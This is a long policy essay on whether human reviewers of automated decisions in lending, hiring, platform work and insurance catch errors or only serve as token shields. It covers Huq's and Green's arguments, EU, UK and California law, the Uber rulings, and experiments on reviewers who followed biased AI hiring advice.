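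Mashaw's argument also gives less support to human final authority than it might seem, because he cares that the person can explain herself to somebody. The employee who confirms refusals in the example never speaks to applicants, so her signature doesn't give them that chance.

### Someone who can change the result

The data scientist Cathy O'Neil describes how Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was denied federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only because "one conscientious human being" looked into it. If nobody had been able to override the check, Taylor could have been left without a home even though the check was wrong.

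*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that research on human oversight usually examines whether the judge, doctor or recruiter exercises sound judgment, when the central question is whether the person being judged can understand and question the decision. For example, a reviewer's full power to override a decision does little for an applicant who cannot reach the reviewer.

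Some challenges do not need human judgment. If the applicant proves that the lender mistyped her income, the software can score her again. But if she argues that the lender should not count payments she missed while in hospital, she is objecting to the rule rather than the data, so a person with authority over the rule has to decide.

Huq points out that a right to appeal also has drawbacks. Catherine Taylor would use it, but so would people the system had correctly refused, whom he calls Elizabeth Taylors. Some of them would win their appeals, and not every Catherine Taylor would succeed.

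Automated mistakes also repeat. A careless loan officer wrongs only her own applicants, but a faulty model wrongs everyone who shares the feature it misreads, perhaps at many companies at once. This is roughly what Derek Mobley alleges about his more than 100 rejections by companies that used Workday's software. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good candidates. If their recruiters err independently, the chance that all ten reject the same good candidate is

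0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001,

or one in ten billion. If all ten use one model that errs on the same candidates every time, the chance is 10%. In both cases a good candidate who applies to all ten suffers one wrongful rejection on average, but the shared model puts all the rejections on a tenth of the candidates and shuts them out completely. Real recruiters share some prejudices, so the true difference is smaller.

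A human reviewer reduces this danger only if she sometimes disagrees with the model, and for good reasons. But once somebody notices the repeated error, a supplier can correct one model faster than ten employers can retrain their recruiters. So the argument supports having people compare results across many cases at least as much as it supports having someone approve each case.

### The record of statistical rules

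The case against giving a human the last word starts from many studies comparing experts with formulas. *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (Meehl, 1954) reviewed about twenty that predicted outcomes such as success on parole or in training. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald, Lebow and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. In many studies the two were about equally accurate, but a formula is usually cheaper to run.

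Bail is a harder test, because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, partly solved this problem with data from New York City, where cases reach judges more or less at random and some judges release more people than others. They used an algorithm to choose which of the defendants released by lenient judges to jail, until the share jailed matched a stricter judge's. They could then compare the results of the algorithm's choices with the results of the stricter judge's.

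In their simulation of a full switch to the algorithm, the share of defendants who missed court dates fell by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Alternatively, the city could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. The judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%. Huq cites a similar estimate for domestic violence cases, where an algorithm could cut the share of released defendants who offended again from 20% to 10%.

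These studies measure predictions, but a judge also weighs other concerns. If she releases a risky defendant because he would lose his job in jail and his children would have no income, she may have judged the risk correctly. The New York team checked whether other aims, such as avoiding racial disparities, could explain the gap, but they could not check everything a judge might properly care about.

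Human decisions also vary with the person who makes them. In 2005, the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines, which Huq regards as a very simple algorithm. He cites the legal scholar Crystal Yang, who found that differences between judges then doubled, so that a defendant could get six more months in prison just because they were assigned a harsher judge. Some studies found that racial disparities grew too. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a guideline can be consistently too harsh, and Huq accepts that a disparity alone does not prove an arrangement is bad. Still, a defendant who gets the extra six months would struggle to see the judge's freedom as individual justice.

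### When a second look adds errors

It might seem best to combine the two and let a person correct the machine's mistakes. But a reviewer can also spoil decisions that were right. Let e be the share of refusals that are mistaken, c the share of mistaken refusals that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of correct refusals that she wrongly reverses. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

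c × e > w × (1 − e).

The more accurate a system is, the more accurate its reviewer must be to reduce the total number of errors. At the earlier error rate of 3%, 30 of every 1,000 refusals are mistaken. If the employee corrects half of them but wrongly reverses 5% of the other 970, she removes 15 errors and adds about 49, so the total rises from 30 to about 64. If a much worse model got 200 refusals wrong, the same employee would remove 100 errors and add 40, and the total would fall from 200 to 140.

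Huq cites several studies in which probation officers adjusted a statistical risk score and made it less accurate, and he concludes that human review "seems generally to increase net error rates". That is a broad claim to draw mostly from criminal justice, and experiments with reviewers in other settings have had more varied results. The sum also treats all errors as equally bad. If a wrongful refusal does four times as much harm as a bad loan, the employee's 15 corrections prevent as much harm as 60 bad loans would do, which is more than the harm from the 49 she causes. The right weight might be much higher where a mistake could leave a family without food.

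Review also takes time. At 20 minutes a file, 1,000 refusals take 333 hours, or about 22 hours for each of the 15 mistakes the employee corrects. The American judge Henry Friendly warned that procedural safeguards use up limited resources, and that at some point the benefit of adding another no longer justifies the resources it requires. The lender might help more applicants by spending those hours on improving its data.

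Refusing to rely on a machine can also harm people. The city of Flint in Michigan had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city went back to having people decide where to look, and they found defective pipes far less often. As a result, some residents' defective pipes stayed in the ground for longer.

Huq proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. Under this right, the system should not rely on flawed training data, and it should meet the industry's normal performance standards and the constitutional requirements of due process, privacy and equality. Courts would enforce the right, so an applicant would challenge the model that scored her instead of asking for someone to read her file.

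Huq offers the idea tentatively and leaves the details for later. One difficulty is that a refused applicant can rarely show that the training data were flawed, as the dispute over Workday's bias tests illustrates. Huq argues that individuals acting separately cannot use a right to a human decision to correct their imbalance of power with large organisations. The right he proposes seems to have the same weakness, unless a regulator or a large group of claimants enforces it.

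### If the machine is more accurate

If the lender's model makes fewer mistakes than its employees, even when the worse kind of mistake is given more weight, there is no case for having someone check every refusal in the hope of catching errors. There is still a case for review when the reviewer has information the model lacks. For example, an applicant with a letter from the hospital should get a reviewer who knows how often such letters have mattered in the past.

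The argument about challenge is almost as strong when the system is accurate, because even an accurate system is wrong about some people, and they need someone with the power to reverse the decision. Their position may even get worse as the system improves, since an organisation that trusts its model has less reason to believe people who say it is wrong. The argument from respect doesn't depend on accuracy either, but it requires someone who will listen and perhaps reply, so silently checking the file would not be enough.

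The strongest argument for human final authority is that some decisions require value judgments, and Huq largely accepts it. He thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, including many that courts make. A model may accurately predict who will repay a loan, but that doesn't settle whether a lender should hold a serious illness against an applicant. People can often settle such questions when they write the rules. Sometimes, though, the conflict of values appears only in the details, as when an official has to decide whether a struggling parent has neglected a child. A person then has to judge the individual case.

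Huq mentions that leaving decisions to people also spares legislators from having to specify every aim in advance and lets the law adapt. He adds that a political system can build in this flexibility elsewhere.

Finally, human decisions are slow, and sometimes that is useful. An agency with ten investigators can accuse only a limited number of people of fraud in a week, but with software it can accuse everyone on the register overnight. Huq's example is the armed drone. If a person must authorise each strike, there may be fewer strikes. Greater accuracy does not address this concern about scale, and may make it worse by encouraging wider use. But delay is harmful when the agency is paying benefits, so this argument supports human authority over coercive decisions more than over decisions in general.

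### The reviewer as a shield

The arguments so far assume that the person with the last word can use it. Often she cannot, and then her presence may protect the organisation instead of the applicant. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared such a person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the system and the company behind it.

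The employee who confirms the lender's refusals could easily end up in this role. She sees only a score and a button, but if a newspaper finds that the lender has wrongly refused hundreds of people, the lender can announce that a trained employee approved every refusal and send her for more training.

Some institutions may instead blame the software. Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, argues that they say either that the system acted alone or that a person decided, depending on which account places the decision outside their control. Montgomery calls the reviewer's position "agency without authority". The records show that the reviewer approved the decision, but not whether she had any other practical option.

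The evidence that institutions switch between the two accounts is fairly thin. Montgomery's main examples are Air Canada, which on the tribunal's reading blamed its chatbot, and Workday, which says employers make the decisions. Neither company used both defences, but an organisation that could use either would have an obvious reason to pick the one that would cost it less.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase "human in the loop". Humanwashing, a term they model on greenwashing, means using such language to make a system look as good as possible without showing what the person does or whether it helps. They trace the loop to robotics, where signals travel from sensors to a controller and back to the machine's moving parts, and a person can take over the controls. A loan decision usually has no such return path. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague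 "in the loop" means only keeping her informed, without expecting her to act. The phrase can therefore suggest that a person has control when they are little more than informed.

Some laws give companies a reason to claim that a human is involved in a decision. A proposed EU directive on AI liability, which the European Commission has since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a person played a role. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* argues that companies can avoid the GDPR's protections just by setting up a review department, which moves the burden to reviewers with little power. Whether such a department would satisfy the law depends on how much its reviewers do.

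### What 41 policies take for granted

Governments have often relied on the same reassurance. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default answer among US policymakers. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and sorted them by what they require. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require the human contribution to be meaningful. He then compared these requirements with research on how people actually use algorithms.

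Green found two flaws in these policies. First, they depend on people overseeing algorithms effectively, which the evidence suggests people mostly cannot do. The second flaw follows from the first. If everyone believes an official will catch the errors, an agency can introduce an algorithm that would otherwise be too unreliable or controversial to use. The policies then legitimise flawed systems and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm.

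In Green's view, this allows agencies to promote an algorithm as an improvement on human judgment and then answer doubts about it by pointing to the humans in charge. In one of his cases, Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match, and the police chief blamed poor detective work rather than the software. He may have been right about the detectives, but if the department relied on them to catch false matches, their failure was also a failure of the system the department had chosen to use.

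The second flaw is harder to establish than the first. A survey of policies shows what governments wrote, but not how many agencies would have rejected an algorithm if they had been unable to promise human oversight. Green makes a plausible argument here about incentives, illustrates it with cases, and has not abandoned it. He told the *Financial Times* that human oversight does not always work, partly because overseers have many cases and little time, according to the Ford School (2025) at the University of Michigan, where he teaches.

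### How to take the shield away

The simplest reply is to keep the organisation responsible whatever the reviewer does. Montgomery also places responsibility with the institutions behind the software. If a lender must answer for a refusal whether or not an employee confirmed it, the employee's signature gives the lender no legal advantage. The lender then has a reason to pay for review only when the harm it prevents outweighs its cost.

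This works better in court than inside the lender, which can still discipline the employee after a scandal. She deserves some blame if she had the file, enough time and the authority to overturn the refusal, but confirmed it without reading the file. She deserves very little if she had only the score.

A second reply is to name an executive who answers for the whole system. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls oversight "fictional human oversight" when the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently. It recommends that organisations make one person responsible for the system from end to end and decide in advance which failures will stop it. An executive can change the cut-off, hire more reviewers or drop the supplier, so her responsibility matches her control far better than the employee's does. But she could become a more senior crumple zone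 if the board would never let her switch the system off. The stopping rule matters because, if the lender has already agreed to suspend automatic refusals once 5% of a sample turn out to be mistaken, she does not first have to win an argument about lost revenue.

Green's own reply is the most demanding, and would move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution in two stages. First, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works. Second, the public would have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the system.

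A private lender has no electorate, though a regulator could ask it for the same evidence. That evidence may be hard to produce. The lender could plant known errors, such as mistyped incomes, in 500 old files and count how many its reviewers found. It could not easily test whether they recognise good borrowers whom the model underrates, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Reviewers who know they are being tested may also read more carefully than usual.

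Green and Huq agree that adding a person is not a general remedy for a flawed system, but they would place the burden of proof differently. Green would make the agency wait until it has evidence, while Huq worries about the mistakes people will keep making in the meantime. Waiting does little harm when it means going without a new power, as with facial recognition in policing, but more when people already make the decision slowly and badly, as they did with Flint's pipes.

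## When does the law require a human, and what counts as real involvement?

Legislators in Europe and the United States already require human involvement in many consequential decisions, without waiting for the evidence that Green would demand. The laws differ in when a person must be involved. Some require a person to make the decision. Others let software decide but give the person affected a right to ask for a human afterwards. The EU's AI Act mainly requires that people can watch a system and stop it, whether or not anyone approves each result.

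Baum and Laux write that lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring human approval, whereas human oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act gives people the power to intervene. They compare the required approval to a gate and the power to intervene to a switch.

### Decisions that a person has to take

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers work that companies such as Uber and Deliveroo organise through apps. Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that harms the worker as much. The rule also protects self-employed workers, so a courier doesn't have to prove that the platform employs her. Under Article 11, the platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and must answer a request for review within two weeks.

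Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only four of the EU's 27 members did so in time. In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) listed three of them: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Lithuania had joined them by the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian news report that relies on a count by EUobserver. Some other countries, including Sweden and Bulgaria, already met parts of the directive. Eight governments, including Germany's, had not published a draft by late November.

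A directive does not by itself bind private companies, so until Germany passes a law implementing it, a courier there generally cannot sue a platform for breaking Article 10. She can still rely on the GDPR, which applies directly.

Several US states have a similar rule for health insurance. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, software may not deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that finding, and they must first consider the patient's own history and circumstances. Arizona passed a law in 2025 that requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent medical judgment. The Arizona rule applies only to denials, so an insurer can still let software approve treatment, as the example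 lender automates its offers.

Under these health laws, a regulator does not have to work out whether the reviewer understands medicine, because she already holds a licence, which she could lose. But the licence does not show that she read the file. California has since extended this reliance on licensed professionals to treatment itself with AB 1979, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

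On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which will apply from 1 July 2027. Under the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision, who can use the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If that person concludes the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

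The reviewer's conclusion therefore binds the employer, which gives her more power than most reviewers have. But the act does not require her to have any training, and the word "corroborate" may lead her to look for evidence that supports the software's output. Suppose a warehouse's software flags a worker for packing 20% fewer boxes than his target. A reviewer who checks the log and finds the same 20% shortfall has arguably corroborated the output. If the worker was slow because the conveyor kept breaking down, she might learn that only by asking him, which the act does not require.

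SB 947 is also narrower than the bill of the same name that Newsom vetoed in 2025. The earlier bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). The new act doesn't protect a California driver who works as an independent contractor if an app closes his account, whereas a driver in Italy now has the right to a human decision.

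### Asking for a person afterwards

Article 22 of the GDPR limits when organisations may make solely automated decisions and provides for human review afterwards. Where a contract or the person's explicit consent makes such a decision lawful, the organisation must at least let that person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has written that these safeguards "cannot be token gestures".

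The UK relaxed its rules on 5 February 2026. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR now let organisations take solely automated decisions in most circumstances if they provide safeguards. Article 22C, in *Chapter III Rights of the data subject*, requires organisations to tell people about the decision and let those people make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

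A UK lender could therefore dismiss the employee who confirms refusals and let the software send the letters, as long as someone reconsiders the decision when an applicant objects. This is cheaper, because staff review only the cases where someone has given a reason to think the decision was wrong. But the decision takes effect in the meantime. That may be tolerable for someone who wants a loan for a new kitchen, but much less so for someone whose only income comes through an app.

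Later review also helps only people who know they can ask for it. In a survey by the Dutch data protection authority, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

The EU may move in the same direction as the UK. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. PPC Land reports that the proposal would let an organisation fully automate a decision even if a person could have made it. At present, a company that claims it had to automate a decision to perform a contract can expect the objection that an employee could have made it.

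EU law has become stricter for loans. The new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026 through national laws, gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. Under Article 18, they can get an explanation of the assessment, give their own view, and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. The lender must tell refused applicants about this right. Unlike the GDPR's right to human intervention, this one does not require the processing to be *solely* automated, so applicants can ask for a review even if an employee confirmed the refusal.

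### Systems that people must be able to stop

The AI Act's main provisions on human oversight place duties on both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help that person stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output and look less hard for evidence against it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

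Neither article generally requires a person to approve individual decisions. The lender could comply with both while its software refused applicants automatically, as long as a capable person could intervene. It would still have to comply with the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive.

The exception is remote biometric identification, which includes systems that pick people out of a crowd by their faces. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose that each checker wrongly accepts 20% of false matches. If they judge independently, both accept the same false match only

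0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04,

or 4%, of the time. If the second checker sees the first one's verdict and simply agrees, the figure stays at 20%, so the word "separately" matters a great deal.

The two-person rule has a large gap because it does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match can do the most damage in these areas, as the wrongful arrest in Detroit illustrates.

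None of these duties applies yet. Like the duties to inform deployers, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including remote biometric identification. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, they start on 2 August 2028.

When the duties apply, the lender may be tempted to name the employee who confirms refusals as the system's overseer. Baum and Laux warn that the same person can hold both roles, and they treat this as a design problem. An overseer should notice if the reviewers start approving everything, which is hard if she is one of them.

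### Two official tests

Under data protection law, human review helps to determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it is one of the safeguards if the decision is, as the law firm Shoosmiths explained to London's local councils in *Humans in the Lead* (2026). An organisation that wants to show that its decisions are not solely automated needs the review to come before the decision.

In the UK, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", under *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone assessing human involvement must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can also make regulations on whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular kinds of case.

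The ICO published its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May. The guidance was still marked as a draft on the ICO's website in mid-June. According to Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, the draft requires human involvement to be active, and the reviewer to have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing or building the system does not count as involvement, because that work is finished before there is a case to decide. The example lender therefore could not count the work of the credit committee that chose the cut-off of 600 as human involvement.

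The draft excludes systems that only apply rules a person has already set, such as accepting or declining payment cards by type. A rule against lending to anyone under 18 would fit this exclusion much better than the lender's rule of refusing everyone who scores below 600, though the lender might argue that its rule qualifies too. The lender's software applies that rule to a score from a model that learned its own weights, and no person decided how many points to deduct for a missed payment.

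The ICO's earlier guidance was more specific about the reviewer's position. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarised it as requiring that reviewers have the authority to override the output and be confident that nobody will penalise them for doing so. Mondaq's *ICO blogs on meaningfulness of human involvement in AI systems* reports that guidance from the ICO and the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, also expected reviewers to consider all the available input data and any additional factors. Organisations can easily neglect the requirement for confidence. If a lender gives an employee full authority on paper but makes her justify every override to her manager, and no confirmations, she will soon learn that it is easier to confirm the output.

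Organisations do not seem to have adopted this advice. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO also found that many employers wrongly thought their recruitment tools only supported human decisions.

California's privacy regulator has a more precise test. Its regulations on automated decision-making technology, which it finalised in 2025 (MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* covers them alongside that year's AI laws), apply to businesses already using such technology from 1 January 2027. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer:

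- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision; and
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If any of these is missing, the business must normally tell people in advance that it uses the technology and let them opt out. It often doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

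A business can check its procedures against this list more easily than against the word "meaningful". The list is less demanding than the ICO's draft in one respect, because it requires the reviewer to know how to use a score but not when the score tends to be wrong. The regulations have limited effect on lending. They name lending as a covered decision but exempt personal information covered by federal financial privacy law, which is much of what an ordinary lender collects from applicants.

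### Uber's reviewers

Uber drivers took the question of token review to court in the Netherlands after the company closed several drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber maintained that its staff had investigated each case. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. The appeal court also observed that Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge those staff had.

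The two courts differed mainly over how much Uber had to prove. The appeal court's approach seems right, because the drivers had no way to find out who had looked at their files or for how long. Under that approach, good reviewers may not be enough for other organisations either, unless they keep evidence of what the reviewers knew and did.

In a much larger case, the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of 824,990,000 euros against Uber on 21 August 2026 for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022, and for telling drivers too little about those decisions. The complaint came from 171 drivers in France, through a human rights organisation. Uber's software had suspended accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently closed some when ratings stayed low. PPC Land calculates that the fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a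 legal maximum of 4%.

The fine is only a limited guide to what counts as token review. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator's account of the case, the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". The authority therefore did not have to decide how much a reviewer must do. Uber has appealed and says it does have human reviews, Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The authority says the company has stopped the practice.

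The case is more informative about timing. The authority treated even temporary suspensions as decisions with serious effects, because drivers immediately lost their platform income. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have looked at these decisions first. On that view, a platform that automatically suspends a driver on Friday and has someone check the file on Monday has already made an automated decision. This is hard on platforms when the suspected fraud is dangerous, for example if a stranger seems to be using a driver's account. A law could reasonably allow a short emergency suspension in such cases.

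Draft guidance from the Dutch authority in March 2025 says a reviewer must have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when the case calls for it, according to PPC Land. The duty to use that authority goes further than California's test, which requires only that the reviewer have the authority and analyse the case. It is also harder to enforce, because somebody has to show that a particular case called for an override.

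| Source | Authority | Competence | Information | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICO, 2026 draft and earlier guidance | Can override without fear of penalty | Trained to understand the system's logic, limits and risks | All available input data and other relevant factors | While the decision is being taken; design work does not count |
| California privacy regulations | Can make or change the decision | Knows how to interpret and use the output | The output and anything else relevant | Before the decision; a later appeal can replace the opt-out |
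| Amsterdam Court of Appeal, 2023 | Involvement must be more than symbolic | The organisation must show qualifications and knowledge | No list | Before the account closes |
| Dutch authority, 2025 draft and 2026 fine | Can overrule, and does so when warranted | Not a ground of the fine | Not a ground of the fine | Before even a temporary suspension |
| SB 947 | Employer cannot use output she finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading | No requirement | Data behind the output, or other evidence | Before discipline or dismissal |

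### The employee with the confirm button

The lender's employee would probably fail the UK, Californian and Dutch tests. She sees the score before the letter goes out, so the timing is right, but she has nothing to analyse because she has neither the application file nor an explanation of the score. Nobody has taught her when the model tends to go wrong. If she isn't allowed to make an offer to anyone who scores below 600, she also has no authority to change those decisions.

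SB 947 would not apply because it covers employees, not borrowers. In a dismissal case, a similar reviewer who saw only a score would also fail to meet its requirements, because she would have nothing to corroborate the score.

Suppose the lender now gives her the file and the main factors behind the score, trains her for a week, and lets her approve a loan. She then meets the written conditions in California and most of those in the UK. But if she still has to deal with 300 refusals in an eight-hour day, she has 96 seconds for each. None of the tests sets a minimum time, but a regulator could reasonably doubt that anyone can analyse credit files at that pace all day.

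How often she agrees with the model is limited evidence of whether her review is genuine. If 3% of refusals are mistaken, a perfect reviewer would still confirm 970 out of 1,000. In its 2019 guidance, the ICO was concerned about reviewers who routinely agree *and* cannot show that they genuinely assessed the output. A record of which documents she opened, and a sentence on why the refusal was right, would help the lender show this more than a reasonable number of overrides would. If the lender looked only at the number of overrides, it could tell her to reverse one refusal in fifty, which would make her review look independent without improving it.

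If her review fails the test, the lender may still be acting lawfully. In the UK, it must provide the four safeguards. Under the GDPR, it also needs one of the exceptions, such as the applicant's explicit consent. SCHUFA suggests that the supplier has taken an automated decision too, because the lender refuses nearly everyone with a low score.

### Review as a way around the rules

How tempting it is to add a token reviewer depends on what the alternatives cost. Suppose a UK lender refuses 10,000 people a year. It could choose among these arrangements:

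| Arrangement | Calculation | Staff time a year |
|---|---|---|
| A real review before each refusal | 10,000 × 20 minutes | 3,333 hours |
| Automatic refusals, with a review for the 4% who ask | 400 × 30 minutes | 200 hours |
| A token confirmation, with no review afterwards | 10,000 × 10 seconds | 28 hours |

The token confirmation costs the lender least and is the worst for applicants, because nobody considers their case before or after the refusal. If the confirmation does not count as meaningful involvement, it is also unlawful, because the lender has not provided the safeguards it then owes. But the applicant receives only a letter saying that an employee reviewed her application. She would have to suspect that this was untrue and persuade the ICO to investigate.

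The Platform Work Directive has a similar problem. Article 10 requires a human to make the decision to close an account, but does not say what that person must know or consider first. A platform could try to comply by having someone click a confirm button. Article 11 is probably the worker's best protection against that, because it gives her written reasons and a review both when an automated system made the decision and when it only supported it.

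SB 947 also gives employers an incentive to understate their reliance on a system, because the duties to corroborate a decision and notify the employee apply only when the employer relies "primarily" on it. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) notes that the statute does not define the word, so an employer that calls the score one factor among many can argue that it owes the employee no notice. The act partly addresses this by shifting the burden of proof once someone shows that the employer used such a system to discipline an employee. The employer must then prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied. However, an employee who gets no notice may never learn that the employer used a system. The civil penalty is only 500 dollars per violation, though a court can also award punitive damages and legal fees.

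The Consumer Credit Directive addresses the incentive more directly. Applicants can ask for a review whenever the assessment involves automated processing, so a token confirmation no longer saves the lender any time. With the same numbers, the lender would spend 28 hours on confirmations and still have to do 200 hours of reviews, so it would do better to drop the confirmations.

The drawback is that even a lender with careful reviewers owes the second review. If it already spends 3,333 hours reading files, another 200 adds 6% to its costs, and fewer applicants should have reason to question the first review. The extra work seems reasonable for a rule that does not depend on what the employee was thinking during those 96 seconds. The second review could also become a formality, but the applicant would find it easier to notice, because she will have given her reasons and can see whether the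 reply addresses them.

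## Do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

Most organisations that use AI say that people check its output. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a UK government survey in which 84% of businesses that had adopted AI said they checked its output, 67% said they did so to a significant extent, and 2% reported no oversight. In another survey, 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review, according to the researcher Kyra Wilson in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

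These surveys count checks but not the mistakes they caught. To measure whether review removes more errors than it adds, a researcher has to know which outputs were wrong. In an experiment, the researcher can plant the errors, but participants lose little by missing them. Court and agency records cover decisions people made with real consequences, but they often don't show what the right decision would have been.

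### Biased advice about job applicants

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) planted racial bias in AI hiring advice. They asked 528 people to shortlist candidates for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were men from one other group (Asian, Black or Hispanic). The fifth lacked the qualifications for the job, which helped disguise the purpose of the study. The researchers had matched the other four for quality, so an AI that consistently preferred one race was making a mistake.

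Each participant did one round without advice and three with recommendations from a simulated AI. An even-handed version recommended one candidate from each racial group, and the most biased version recommended two candidates from the same group. A moderately biased version copied preferences that the researchers had measured in real language models.

Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose the two groups at equal rates. With biased advice, they chose the favoured group up to 90% of the time. This happened whether the bias matched common stereotypes or contradicted them, so participants were not just using the AI as an excuse for their own prejudices. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference.

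The 90% is easy to misread. Participants chose three people, so favouring a group meant giving it two of the three places. Assuming that nobody picked the unqualified candidate, a group favoured 90% of the time gets an average of

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 places,

and the other group gets 1.1. Each favoured candidate then has a 95% chance of an interview and each of the others 55%, compared with 75% for everyone when the choice is even. That is still a serious disadvantage for people with equally good CVs.

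The study is better evidence that reviewers overlook a racial pattern than that they would choose a worse candidate on an AI's advice. The four matched candidates were equally good, so following the advice did not mean choosing a worse one. Participants also saw biased advice in only two rounds, and a recruiter who saw 200 such lists might notice the pattern. Some participants did resist the biased advice. Wilson said that people accepted the bias "unless bias is obvious", and those who first took a test of their unconscious associations were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype.

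An earlier experiment ruled out failure to notice as an excuse. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, run for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The applicants were members of the public who had spent five minutes adding up numbers, as a stand-in for work, and had decided how much of a small loan to repay. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned more if the chosen applicant had done well.

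A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest got advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told those who got the generic model's advice that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

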